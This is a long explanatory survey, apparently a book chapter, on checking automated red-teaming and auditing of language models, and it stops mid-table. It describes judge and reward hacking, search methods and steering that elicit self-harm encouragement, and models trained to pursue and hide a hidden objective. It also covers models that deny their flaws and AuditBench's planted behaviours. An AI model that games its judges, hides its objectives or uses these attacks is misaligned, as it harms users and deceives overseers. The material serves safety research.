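To detect judge hacking, researchers need a better measure than the judge's own score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced an influential design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the score of one large reward model, the "gold" score, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from this model, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

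When they simply picked the best of n replies by proxy score, the gold score roughly followed

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected replies have moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any selection beyond that point makes the replies worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, notes that the curves changed smoothly with the proxy's size and that larger proxies held up better. The gold score was itself a model's output, so the experiment shows how a proxy comes apart from its standard but not whether people would have agreed with that standard.

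### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that bring out a chosen behavior in a target model. A rubric describes the behavior, and a verifier, which is another language model, checks replies against it. Training maximizes

E[log V(a | r, x, y)]

where x is a prompt from the investigator, y is the target model's reply, r is the rubric, and V is the probability the verifier gives to a, the answer that means the behavior is present. Additional terms reward varied and fluent prompts. The verifier's probability is the objective's only link to the behavior, so a reply that the verifier overrates counts as much as a real flaw.

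A search steered by a judge gets little feedback when the behavior it is looking for is rare. If a target model encourages self-harm in one of every 1,000 replies to some prompt, 100 samples will contain no example about 90% of the time, and the prompt will look useless. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI systems, describes this problem in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Transluce's 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* proposes the propensity bound (PRBO) as a solution.

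PRBO takes its samples from a proposal model that shows the behavior more readily than the target model does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes the reward for each sampled reply as the judge's score plus a correction for how likely the reply is under the target model relative to the proposal:

S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

Here S is the judge's score, p is the target model's probability of the reply, and q is the proposal model's. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this reward over the proposal's replies can't exceed the logarithm of the average of e^S over the target model's replies.

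Suppose S is 0 when the judge finds the behavior and a large negative number when it doesn't. The average of e^S is then almost exactly the share of the target model's replies in which the judge finds the behavior. If the proposal always shows the behavior, and the target model is a thousandth as likely as the proposal to give each of those replies, every reply scores log(1/1,000), about −6.9. The bound correctly implies a rate of at least 1 in 1,000. A prompt that makes the replies ten times as likely scores about −4.6, so the search can favor it before the target model has ever shown the behavior.

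*3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown careers page that includes Transluce's summary of the work, describes PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses satisfy written criteria. The bound holds whichever proposal the search uses, but a poor proposal can make it very low, so a low value doesn't show that a behavior is rare. The bound applies to the average reward, and an estimate from a few samples may be too high. It covers only the prompts in question and doesn't measure how often users write similar ones.

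The judge's errors also affect the bound. PRBO gives a valid bound on how often the target model produces replies that the judge flags, including any harmless ones it flags by mistake. The correction can even favor false positives. In the example above, a prompt that produces a real flaw once in 1,000 replies can earn at most −6.9 on average, while one that produces a harmless reply half the time can earn −0.7 if the judge always misreads that reply.

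Transluce used PRBO to search open models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and found some that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. A person can check such an example without relying on the bound, by reading it and sampling the target model again.

### One detector or many rubrics

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write attacks. They used GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

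Their first experiments trained the attacker on one goal at a time. The reward came from garak, an open-source testing tool whose detectors mostly look for patterns in the text. For malware, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security-related script, which often produced code and earned the reward. It also sometimes copied the example in its instructions.

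In the main experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained the attacker on 15 goals, ranging from insults to software product keys. A large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, and a judge used them as its rubric. The attacker's instructions combined many specific aims with many ways to disguise them. The attacks were more complex as a result, and the researchers found no "significant examples" of reward hacking. They suggest that the detailed instructions and varied rubrics prevented it.

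That explanation is plausible, but the goals, the instructions and the type of judge all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. A language model with a rubric might have rejected the vague script requests even if malware had been the only goal. The finding also comes from reading samples, without a systematic human evaluation.

They did use a different measure for part of the final test:

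| Goals | Oracle in the final test | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | A larger judge with the training rubrics | 33.9% | 85% |
| New | garak's detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Both the goals and the oracle changed, so the trained attacker's lower success rate on new goals doesn't measure judge hacking. The success rate was zero for some new goals because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checked. The detectors also missed code in some languages and counted as successes some replies in which the target model refused the exact request but supplied related code. The improvement from 20.9% to 29.4% is still better evidence of a general skill than the 85%, because the main training never rewarded the attacker for satisfying those detectors.

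### Selecting and scoring with one judge

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool that turns a description of a behavior into an automated test. A model studies the description, invents scenarios, plays the user in conversations with the target model, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The researchers compared several judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, and agreed with people most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to its earlier mistakes, which may have favored the Claude models.

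*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds a search that adapts to the target model. In the main experiment, Skapars and Manino tried to make Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, encourage self-harm in 100 scenarios. Google's Gemma 4 26B judged the conversations. One conversation per scenario gave a mean score of 23.5%. Running eight per scenario and mostly keeping the highest-scoring one raised the mean to 51.0%, and the full method, WILT, reached 100%. These percentages are average severity scores, not the share of transcripts that contained the behavior.

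Gemma both chose the transcripts and supplied the reported scores, which alone can produce a large increase. The standard error for single conversations was 1.7 points, which implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or 24 points here. Even if every conversation had been equally bad and the scores had varied only through random judge error, the best of eight would have scored about 48%.

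Skapars and Manino had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the selected transcripts again. If random errors by Gemma explained the whole increase, Sonnet's average should have been close to the single-conversation level. It was 44.3%, so most of the increase seems to appear in both judges' scores. But they don't report Sonnet's score for single conversations, so this comparison assumes that the two judges use the scale similarly.

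The other methods suggest that some of the increase does come from errors specific to Gemma:

| Method | Did Gemma's scores help choose the transcripts? | Gemma | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST-in: add optimized text to the prompt | No | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| FLRT: a variant of BEAST-in | No | 33.5% | 33.4% |
| Best of eight | Yes | 51.0% | 44.3% |
| G-PAIR: revise the approach after each score | Yes | 66.2% | 55.4% |
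| TokenBias: make words related to the behavior more likely | Yes | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| LogitTilt: steer the replies | Yes | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| WILT: G-PAIR and LogitTilt together | Yes | 100.0% | 94.1% |

Scores barely changed for the two methods that didn't use Gemma to choose transcripts, but they fell for all five that did. This doesn't prove that Gemma's scores were too high, because Sonnet may simply give lower scores to moderately bad transcripts. But TokenBias fell by 20 points, apparently because Gemma had scored transcripts too highly when they contained alarming vocabulary.

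Another cause of the rise to 100% is that LogitTilt changes how the target model produces its replies. It chooses each word by combining the model's ordinary probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to encourage self-harm. In a separate test with one reply per scenario, ordinary sampling needed 898 attempts to match the average score of one steered reply for this behavior. Across six combinations of model and behavior, it needed between 11 and 898. A score of 100% shows that the target model can produce such replies when steered, but it doesn't show that the model often does so for users.

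The appendices show that the two judges agree closely, but they report no human labels. The human check of Bloom used a different judge and transcripts that no search had optimized. Skapars and Manino do print excerpts from one scenario, which they picked by a fixed number. The WILT reply in it encourages a distressed user to give up, so at least some of the top scores are correct.

A loose rubric can also inflate scores. The judge that scored transcripts for reinforcing delusions gave a mean of 76% to those that WILT had steered toward a different behavior, encouraging self-harm. Skapars and Manino suspect that the criteria were too vague, although some transcripts may contain both behaviors.

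### Rising scores and wrong answers

Wang tested judge hacking on school math problems, where a program can compare each answer with the correct one. Wang used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models to write solutions that a judge would accept. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A wrong answer that this judge accepts corresponds to an acceptable output that a flaw judge flags.

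The table gives results for the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, at most 58% of the accepted answers could have been correct at the start, even if the judge had accepted every correct one. By the end, the maximum was 27%.

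Wang also trained the models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 percentage points, which it hadn't done with any judge. The smaller model showed no clear improvement, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% in this training, which suggests that the judges did cause the steep falls in the table.

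Accuracy during training would have hidden the problem. As the smaller model trained with the 3B judge, the share of its sampled answers that were correct rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. A check after 50 steps showed that random sampling was mostly just producing more of the answers that were already most likely. When Wang took only the most likely answer to each problem, accuracy had changed by 0.4 points.

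Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be harder to exploit. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, the rank correlation between this initial ability and the eventual depth of judge hacking was −0.69, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge was also harder to exploit, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the two 7B judges in the table show. Wang couldn't determine whether the speed of judge hacking depends more on the judge itself or on how far its ability exceeds the trained model's.

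The experiment used one task, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. It doesn't show how quickly a search would exploit a leading model that judges with a detailed rubric.

### Training against a judge's misses

Judges also miss flaws, and models can learn to exploit those errors too during training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid harmful replies. Most of the rewards came from Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. On a standard test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies but raised no confident false alarms.

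They distinguish the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passes from the amount, which is the number of those passed replies as a percentage of all replies. Suppose a model initially gives 100 harmful replies in 1,000, and Jev confidently passes 10 of them. After training, the model gives 20 harmful replies in 1,000, and Jev confidently passes 8. The share has risen from 10% to 40%, while the amount has fallen from 1% to 0.8%.

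A second judge, Qwen3Guard, which played no part in the reward, measured the harm. When the reward was Jev's probability, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven of them, but it usually became a larger share of the harm that remained. The amount rose in both runs with a yes-or-no reward, which gave the full reward to any reply with a probability of harm below 0.5. This gives the model no reason to improve a harmful reply once its probability is below that threshold.

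If a developer trains a model against a judge and then uses the same judge to search it for flaws, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones the judge can't detect. The search will find few flaws, partly because training removed many and partly because the judge misses a larger share of those that remain.

### The optimizer that deleted the rubric

An optimizer can also exploit the code around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrote another's instructions for rating code quality from 1 to 5, to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken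 instructions.

In the same project, the judge agreed with the reference scores on 80% of the subset used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full suite. This gap is a reason to distrust agreement measured on a tuning set. However, people scored 15 of the suite's 54 codebases, and a model calibrated on their scores rated the other 39, so the full-suite figure mostly measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

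Wahi now lets fixed checks overrule the judge and keeps some test cases hidden from the optimizer. The test suite also includes "canary" cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A search for flaws could similarly include a dummy target that always gives harmless replies, so that any reported success against it would be a false positive. Wahi's evidence comes from running these systems in practice, without a controlled comparison of the safeguards.

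### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A held-out judge, which scores the results but never guides the search, can reveal errors specific to the judge that guided it. Wang had a Llama model grade wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama, but some that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges also fooled Llama. Held-out judges may therefore help least when the judge guiding the search is strong.

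Different judges also share blind spots. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, when about three would be expected if the errors were independent. Lee, Moon and colleagues also collected ten replies from late in training that people had identified as harmful and Jev had confidently passed. None of the language-model judges they tried, including leading models, caught more than one of the ten. Once a team uses a held-out judge's scores to choose outputs, the search is optimizing for that judge's scores too.

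The evidence for varied rubrics is weaker because it comes mainly from Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment, which also changed several other things. Wahi used rubrics differently, but found that repeatedly rewriting one judge's rubric soon stopped helping, which gives some reason to doubt that better wording alone will solve the problem.

Plausibility filters discard text that the target model or a real user would be unlikely to write. Skapars and Manino prevented LogitTilt from choosing any word that the unsteered target model gave a probability below 1 in 10,000. Removing this limit raised the mean score only from 99.5% to 99.6%. Such filters make findings more relevant to ordinary use, but they can't remove fluent mistakes. In one of Wang's examples, the model solved a problem correctly until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The strongest judge accepted the answer,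 and a plausibility filter probably would have too.

Human spot checks have the best support because they don't rely on another model, which may share the first judge's view. In Lee, Moon and colleagues' audit, two people labeled 200 replies from the end of training and found the ten misses that other judges mostly failed to catch. The audit also corrected the held-out judge. Of the replies that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, people considered only 13.3% harmful.

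People can also be fooled. Wang cites research in which training made answers more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. Many flaws also require an expert to recognize. A small sample gives limited assurance. If reviewers read 50 random findings from the last round of a search and all are real flaws, the false share could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. The sample must come from the late rounds because the judge's error rates can change as the search adapts.

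## Experiments with planted flaws, where the right answer is known

Human audits of flagged outputs can't show how many flaws a search missed, because nobody has a list of the flaws it should have found. Researchers can instead train a known flaw into a model and check whether a search finds it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

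Software testers evaluate fuzzers in a similar way, by planting bugs. Suppose they plant 50 bugs in a program, and a fuzzer finds 30 of them along with 12 natural bugs. It has missed 40% of the planted bugs. If natural bugs are equally hard to find, it has also missed about 40% of those, so the program started with about 20 and about eight remain. This estimate is unreliable if the planted bugs were easier to find than the natural ones.

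Unlike a bug seeded in code, which a tester can trigger with a suitable input, a behavior trained into a model has no specific location. It may appear often, rarely or in a form nobody intended, so researchers need to check whether training produced the flaw they wanted.

### A blind game with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate behaviors. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

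Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace an odd behavior to the reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them. The hours below are how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the invented errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature pointed to the documents | 1.5 |
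| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd replies, then an internal feature | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings to replies, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | None found | Over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. Team 1's quick success with it was weaker evidence for the tool than it first seemed, because Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same prompt as the query, would have turned up the same documents.

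All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining sample they received. The training data of a real model may never state its objective, so the game probably overstates how much access to data helps. The game also had only four teams, of different sizes, so its results are not enough to rank the techniques.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviors, although it had useful evidence. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many possible explanations to search through. Without the training data, for instance, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit separately.

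### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. At each stage of training, they had another language model question it in 100 conversations. The questioner got it to reveal its objective before they trained it not to confess. After that training, it almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

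The training against confession used conversations from the same automated questioner, which makes this result less surprising. Two other techniques provide better evidence. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behavior. They exposed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but essentially failed on the replica.

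The replica still exploited the reward-model errors by adding needless decimal places and recommending films at the end of unrelated answers, which anyone could see in an ordinary conversation. The near-zero rate from red teaming covers only admissions of the objective, so it doesn't mean that the outputs looked normal. The researchers ran no auditing game on the replica, so it is unknown whether a human team would have worked out the objective.

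### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a language-model agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. For example, one model flatters every user, another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

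They planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gave the model edited replies with the confessions removed. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two planting methods and two concealment methods produced 56 models.

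The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target model, uses whatever extra tool it has, and stops after writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It then narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
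| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with forced openings | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. This made a large difference because the agent used the plain versions badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

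Even the best tool missed the behavior in 42% of runs, and success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with document training and SFT concealment, but only 22.2% on models with transcript training and KTO concealment. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

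Much of the leading tool's advantage comes from how the researchers planted the flaws. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, runs using batches of raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time. These models had learned from documents about their own behavior, so asking them to continue a document is a good way to recover those descriptions. A flaw that arises naturally may not come from training on such documents.

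### Grading a correct finding

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the true description of the behavior and the agent's predictions, then decides whether any prediction captures the behavior. It is instructed to reject vague answers. Its task is easier than that of most judges because it is given the right answer, but it still has to decide how closely a prediction must match. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reuses the AuditBench investigator to look for planted preferences, avoids some of this ambiguity by counting a report only if it names the exact preference, such as a preference for owls.

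AuditBench doesn't penalize the agent for wrong predictions. One correct prediction and nine false ones count as a complete success, though a developer would have to investigate all ten. The agent also gets no credit for noticing a real flaw that the base model already had. The success rate therefore shows how often the agent misses planted flaws but gives almost no information about its precision. Running the same agent on models without a planted flaw would reveal its false alarms.

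Sixteen runs also leave some uncertainty about each model. If the agent never finds a behavior in 16 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level.

### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained the models with seven methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity.

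One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into a normal stage of training. It averaged 16.3% when they had trained a fresh model on the replies of one that already had the quirk. So a tool's score on planted flaws can fall by more than half with a change of training method, even if the flaw is just as visible in the model's replies. The models had only about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues didn't test whether searches that only converse with a model vary as much.

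Their results suggest that the usual planted flaws are too easy to find. Training a model not to confess makes planted flaws harder to find than natural ones, because developers don't normally teach a model to deny its faults. These two effects may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large either is for the flaws that matter most. AuditBench's miss rates were measured on its own models, and I would be wary of any calculation that applies them to a commercial chatbot.

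Sheshadri and colleagues also give the investigator information that a real auditor lacks. They tell it that someone has planted one specific behavior and that it should ignore refusals and garbled text, though they don't give it the list of 14 behaviors. They also used six of the 14 behaviors to tune their tools, so the success rates on those six may be too high.

### When the planted label is wrong

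Missing a planted flaw counts against a search only if the model actually has the flaw. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to show flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia.

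These were smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the Llama models in AuditBench's main tests. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the Llama models separately and found that each showed its behavior more often than the untrained model, which is a weaker requirement.

Planting a flaw can also add another that nobody intended. Some early AuditBench models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists AuditBench among the studies that reported only how often the target behavior appears. However, AuditBench's appendix includes some checks for side effects,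 and three retrained models kept 95.4% of the base model's performance at following instructions.

The worst case is in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), where the planted flaws were wrong answers in Turkish written by a language model. Each was paired with a correct answer, and judges had to pick the correct one. One judge, GLM-5.2, did so about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 pairs to 500, but disappeared when a different model wrote the wrong answers. This seemed to show an interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the wrong answers.

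Then Ballı read the answers. The program had limited the writer to five tokens, the setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts. None of the intended wrong answers was well formed:

- 81.0% were the start of a conversational filler such as "Of course", cut off after a few words.
- 12.2% were copies of the correct answer, so the pair had no wrong answer to detect.
- 6.8% were other fragments.

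With a higher limit, 98.8% of the wrong answers were valid, and GLM-5.2 picked the correct answer in all 80 sampled cases. The judge's apparent weakness came entirely from the labels. This was one faulty program, so it gives no estimate of how common such errors are.

Ballı also planted errors mechanically, using a program to change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but made it silently leave 20 of them unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20. No such comparison works for free-form wrong answers, so Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 answers from each source before calculating anything. Reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one defective answer if 30% are defective, but it takes 44 if 10% are.

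### Finding a flaw before knowing what it is

The AuditBench agent, unlike a fuzzer, has to guess what kind of flaw it is looking for, and it often failed at this step even when it had good evidence. For a model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that grows more excitable as a conversation goes on, summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent reported sycophancy.

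A good hint can greatly improve an agent's success rate. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 with descriptions from an activation oracle. Repeating the ordinary search might also have worked eventually, but 16 runs can produce 160 predictions, and outside an experiment there is no known answer to check them against.

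Once an investigator has a hypothesis, testing it can be much easier. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small, random share of a model's trainable parameters on examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. They tried this on five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a hidden flaw. Ten interrogation techniques had failed to tell the models in each pair apart, but the fine-tuning did so for all five pairs.

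It also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on examples of this, the behavior reached 64% of its level under full fine-tuning. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search hadn't found in this model.

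The hypothesis doesn't have to be exact. For the AuditBench model that was skeptical of AI regulation, examples that dismissed companies' internal safety reviews were close enough. But Kane and colleagues chose those examples knowing what the planted behavior was, and they haven't tested the method in a realistic audit, where the auditor would first have to think of the topic.

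## Tests that compare outputs with each other

Planting a flaw gives researchers a known right answer for one behavior. They have no such answer for most of what a model does, and many testers of ordinary software lack one too. Those testers often compare outputs with each other instead.

### Three comparisons for ordinary software

Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12 radians. Few people could tell whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check that the results match. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces this method, called metamorphic testing, to a 1998 report. The relation doesn't have to be an equality. For example, adding a word to a search query should never increase the number of results.

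If the two sines differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If they match, both may still be wrong, since a program that always returns twice the sine would pass for every x.

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that are meant to do the same job. If one payroll program deducts 20% in tax and another deducts 25%, at least one is wrong. If both deduct 20%, they may still both be wrong, for example because their developers copied the same outdated tax table.

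Regression testing compares a program's output with that of an earlier version. A difference proves only that the behavior changed, which is correct if, for example, a tax program has been updated for a higher rate. The test can also miss a fault that was already in the earlier version, because the outputs still match.

### Half a million tests on language tasks

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. The most common kind requires the output to stay the same after a harmless change to the input, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on three models that are now old, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, rate sentiment, decide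 whether one sentence follows from another, and name the relation between two people or things.

On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. Three of the researchers read 967 violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations, so the share of real faults among all the violations could differ.

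The most common cause of a false alarm was a bad change to the input. In one test, the tool was supposed to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" and turned "capital" into "apitpul". If the model then gives a different answer, that is little evidence of a flaw in the model.

Repeating a test doesn't filter out these cases. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times. Of the violations they had reviewed, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. Among false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% did, because every run uses the same bad input.

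The test questions came with human labels, so the wrong answers that the relations missed can be counted. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the tests missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. Some of those answers may have been acceptable, because the labels allowed only one answer where several were valid. Charles II, for instance, was both the son and the successor of Charles I. In another 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the changed question wrong. Checking only the original answers would have missed those faults.

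A violation is also harder to act on than a failed software test. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article from the same research group, points out that a developer can trace a failed test to a place in the code and fix it, while the cause of a language model's violation may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

### A changed name on a résumé

Studies of hiring bias use the same kind of test. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses synthetic résumés whose versions differ only in the applicant's name, which is chosen to suggest a race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés. One résumé in each pair has a name associated with White applicants, and the other has a name associated with Black applicants.

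Suppose a model that screens applicants for a bookkeeping job recommends an interview for Emily Walsh but not for Maria Lopez, whose résumé is otherwise identical. A name has no bearing on bookkeeping, so this looks like a clear fault, unless the résumé includes a certificate issued to Emily Walsh and the test changed only the name at the top. In that case, Lopez's application contains someone else's certificate, and a careful recruiter would hesitate too. The tester can fix this by changing the name wherever it appears.

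For a different job that requires Spanish, the model might recommend only Lopez, even though neither résumé mentions languages. Her name is weak evidence that she speaks Spanish, so changing the name also changes some relevant information. An employer that forbids such inferences will consider the difference a flaw, but others may not. The rule that a recommendation shouldn't depend on the name is a small specification, and someone has to decide whether to adopt it. Paraphrases require similar decisions. For example, changing "led the audit" to "worked on the audit" keeps most of the meaning but removes the evidence of seniority.

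The tester also has to decide whether to count every difference in verdicts or only the net difference between groups. A model that randomly recommends an interview 60% of the time will give two identical résumés different verdicts 48% of the time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* counts the differences in each direction and reports the gap. If 900 of the 24,024 pairs favored the White-associated name and 600 favored the other, the gap would be 1.2 percentage points. If 750 pairs favored each name, the gap would be zero, even though the model would have violated the strict rule of identical verdicts 1,500 times.

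A program can easily compare two yes-or-no recommendations. If the model writes a paragraph about each applicant, a judge is usually needed again to decide whether the paragraphs make the same recommendation. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score the similarity of two texts, and treated scores above 0.8 as a match. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because this method failed to match different ways of saying that the answer was unknown. There were no false alarms of this kind in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one, because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, but its mistakes still produce false alarms and missed faults.

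### Chess positions and forecasts

Comparing outputs is especially useful when nobody can check the answers directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same.

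In one version of the test, the ratings of a position and its rotated or mirrored copies differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of random positions. Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to increase the difference, and the share rose to between 0.2% and 0.5%. A position and its copies should have exactly the same rating, so the search had no judge to exploit, and every large difference it found was a real error in at least one rating. A search that relied on paraphrases could raise its score by finding inaccurate ones.

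Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models for forecasts. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. The table shows how often the models' forecasts violated four such rules by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
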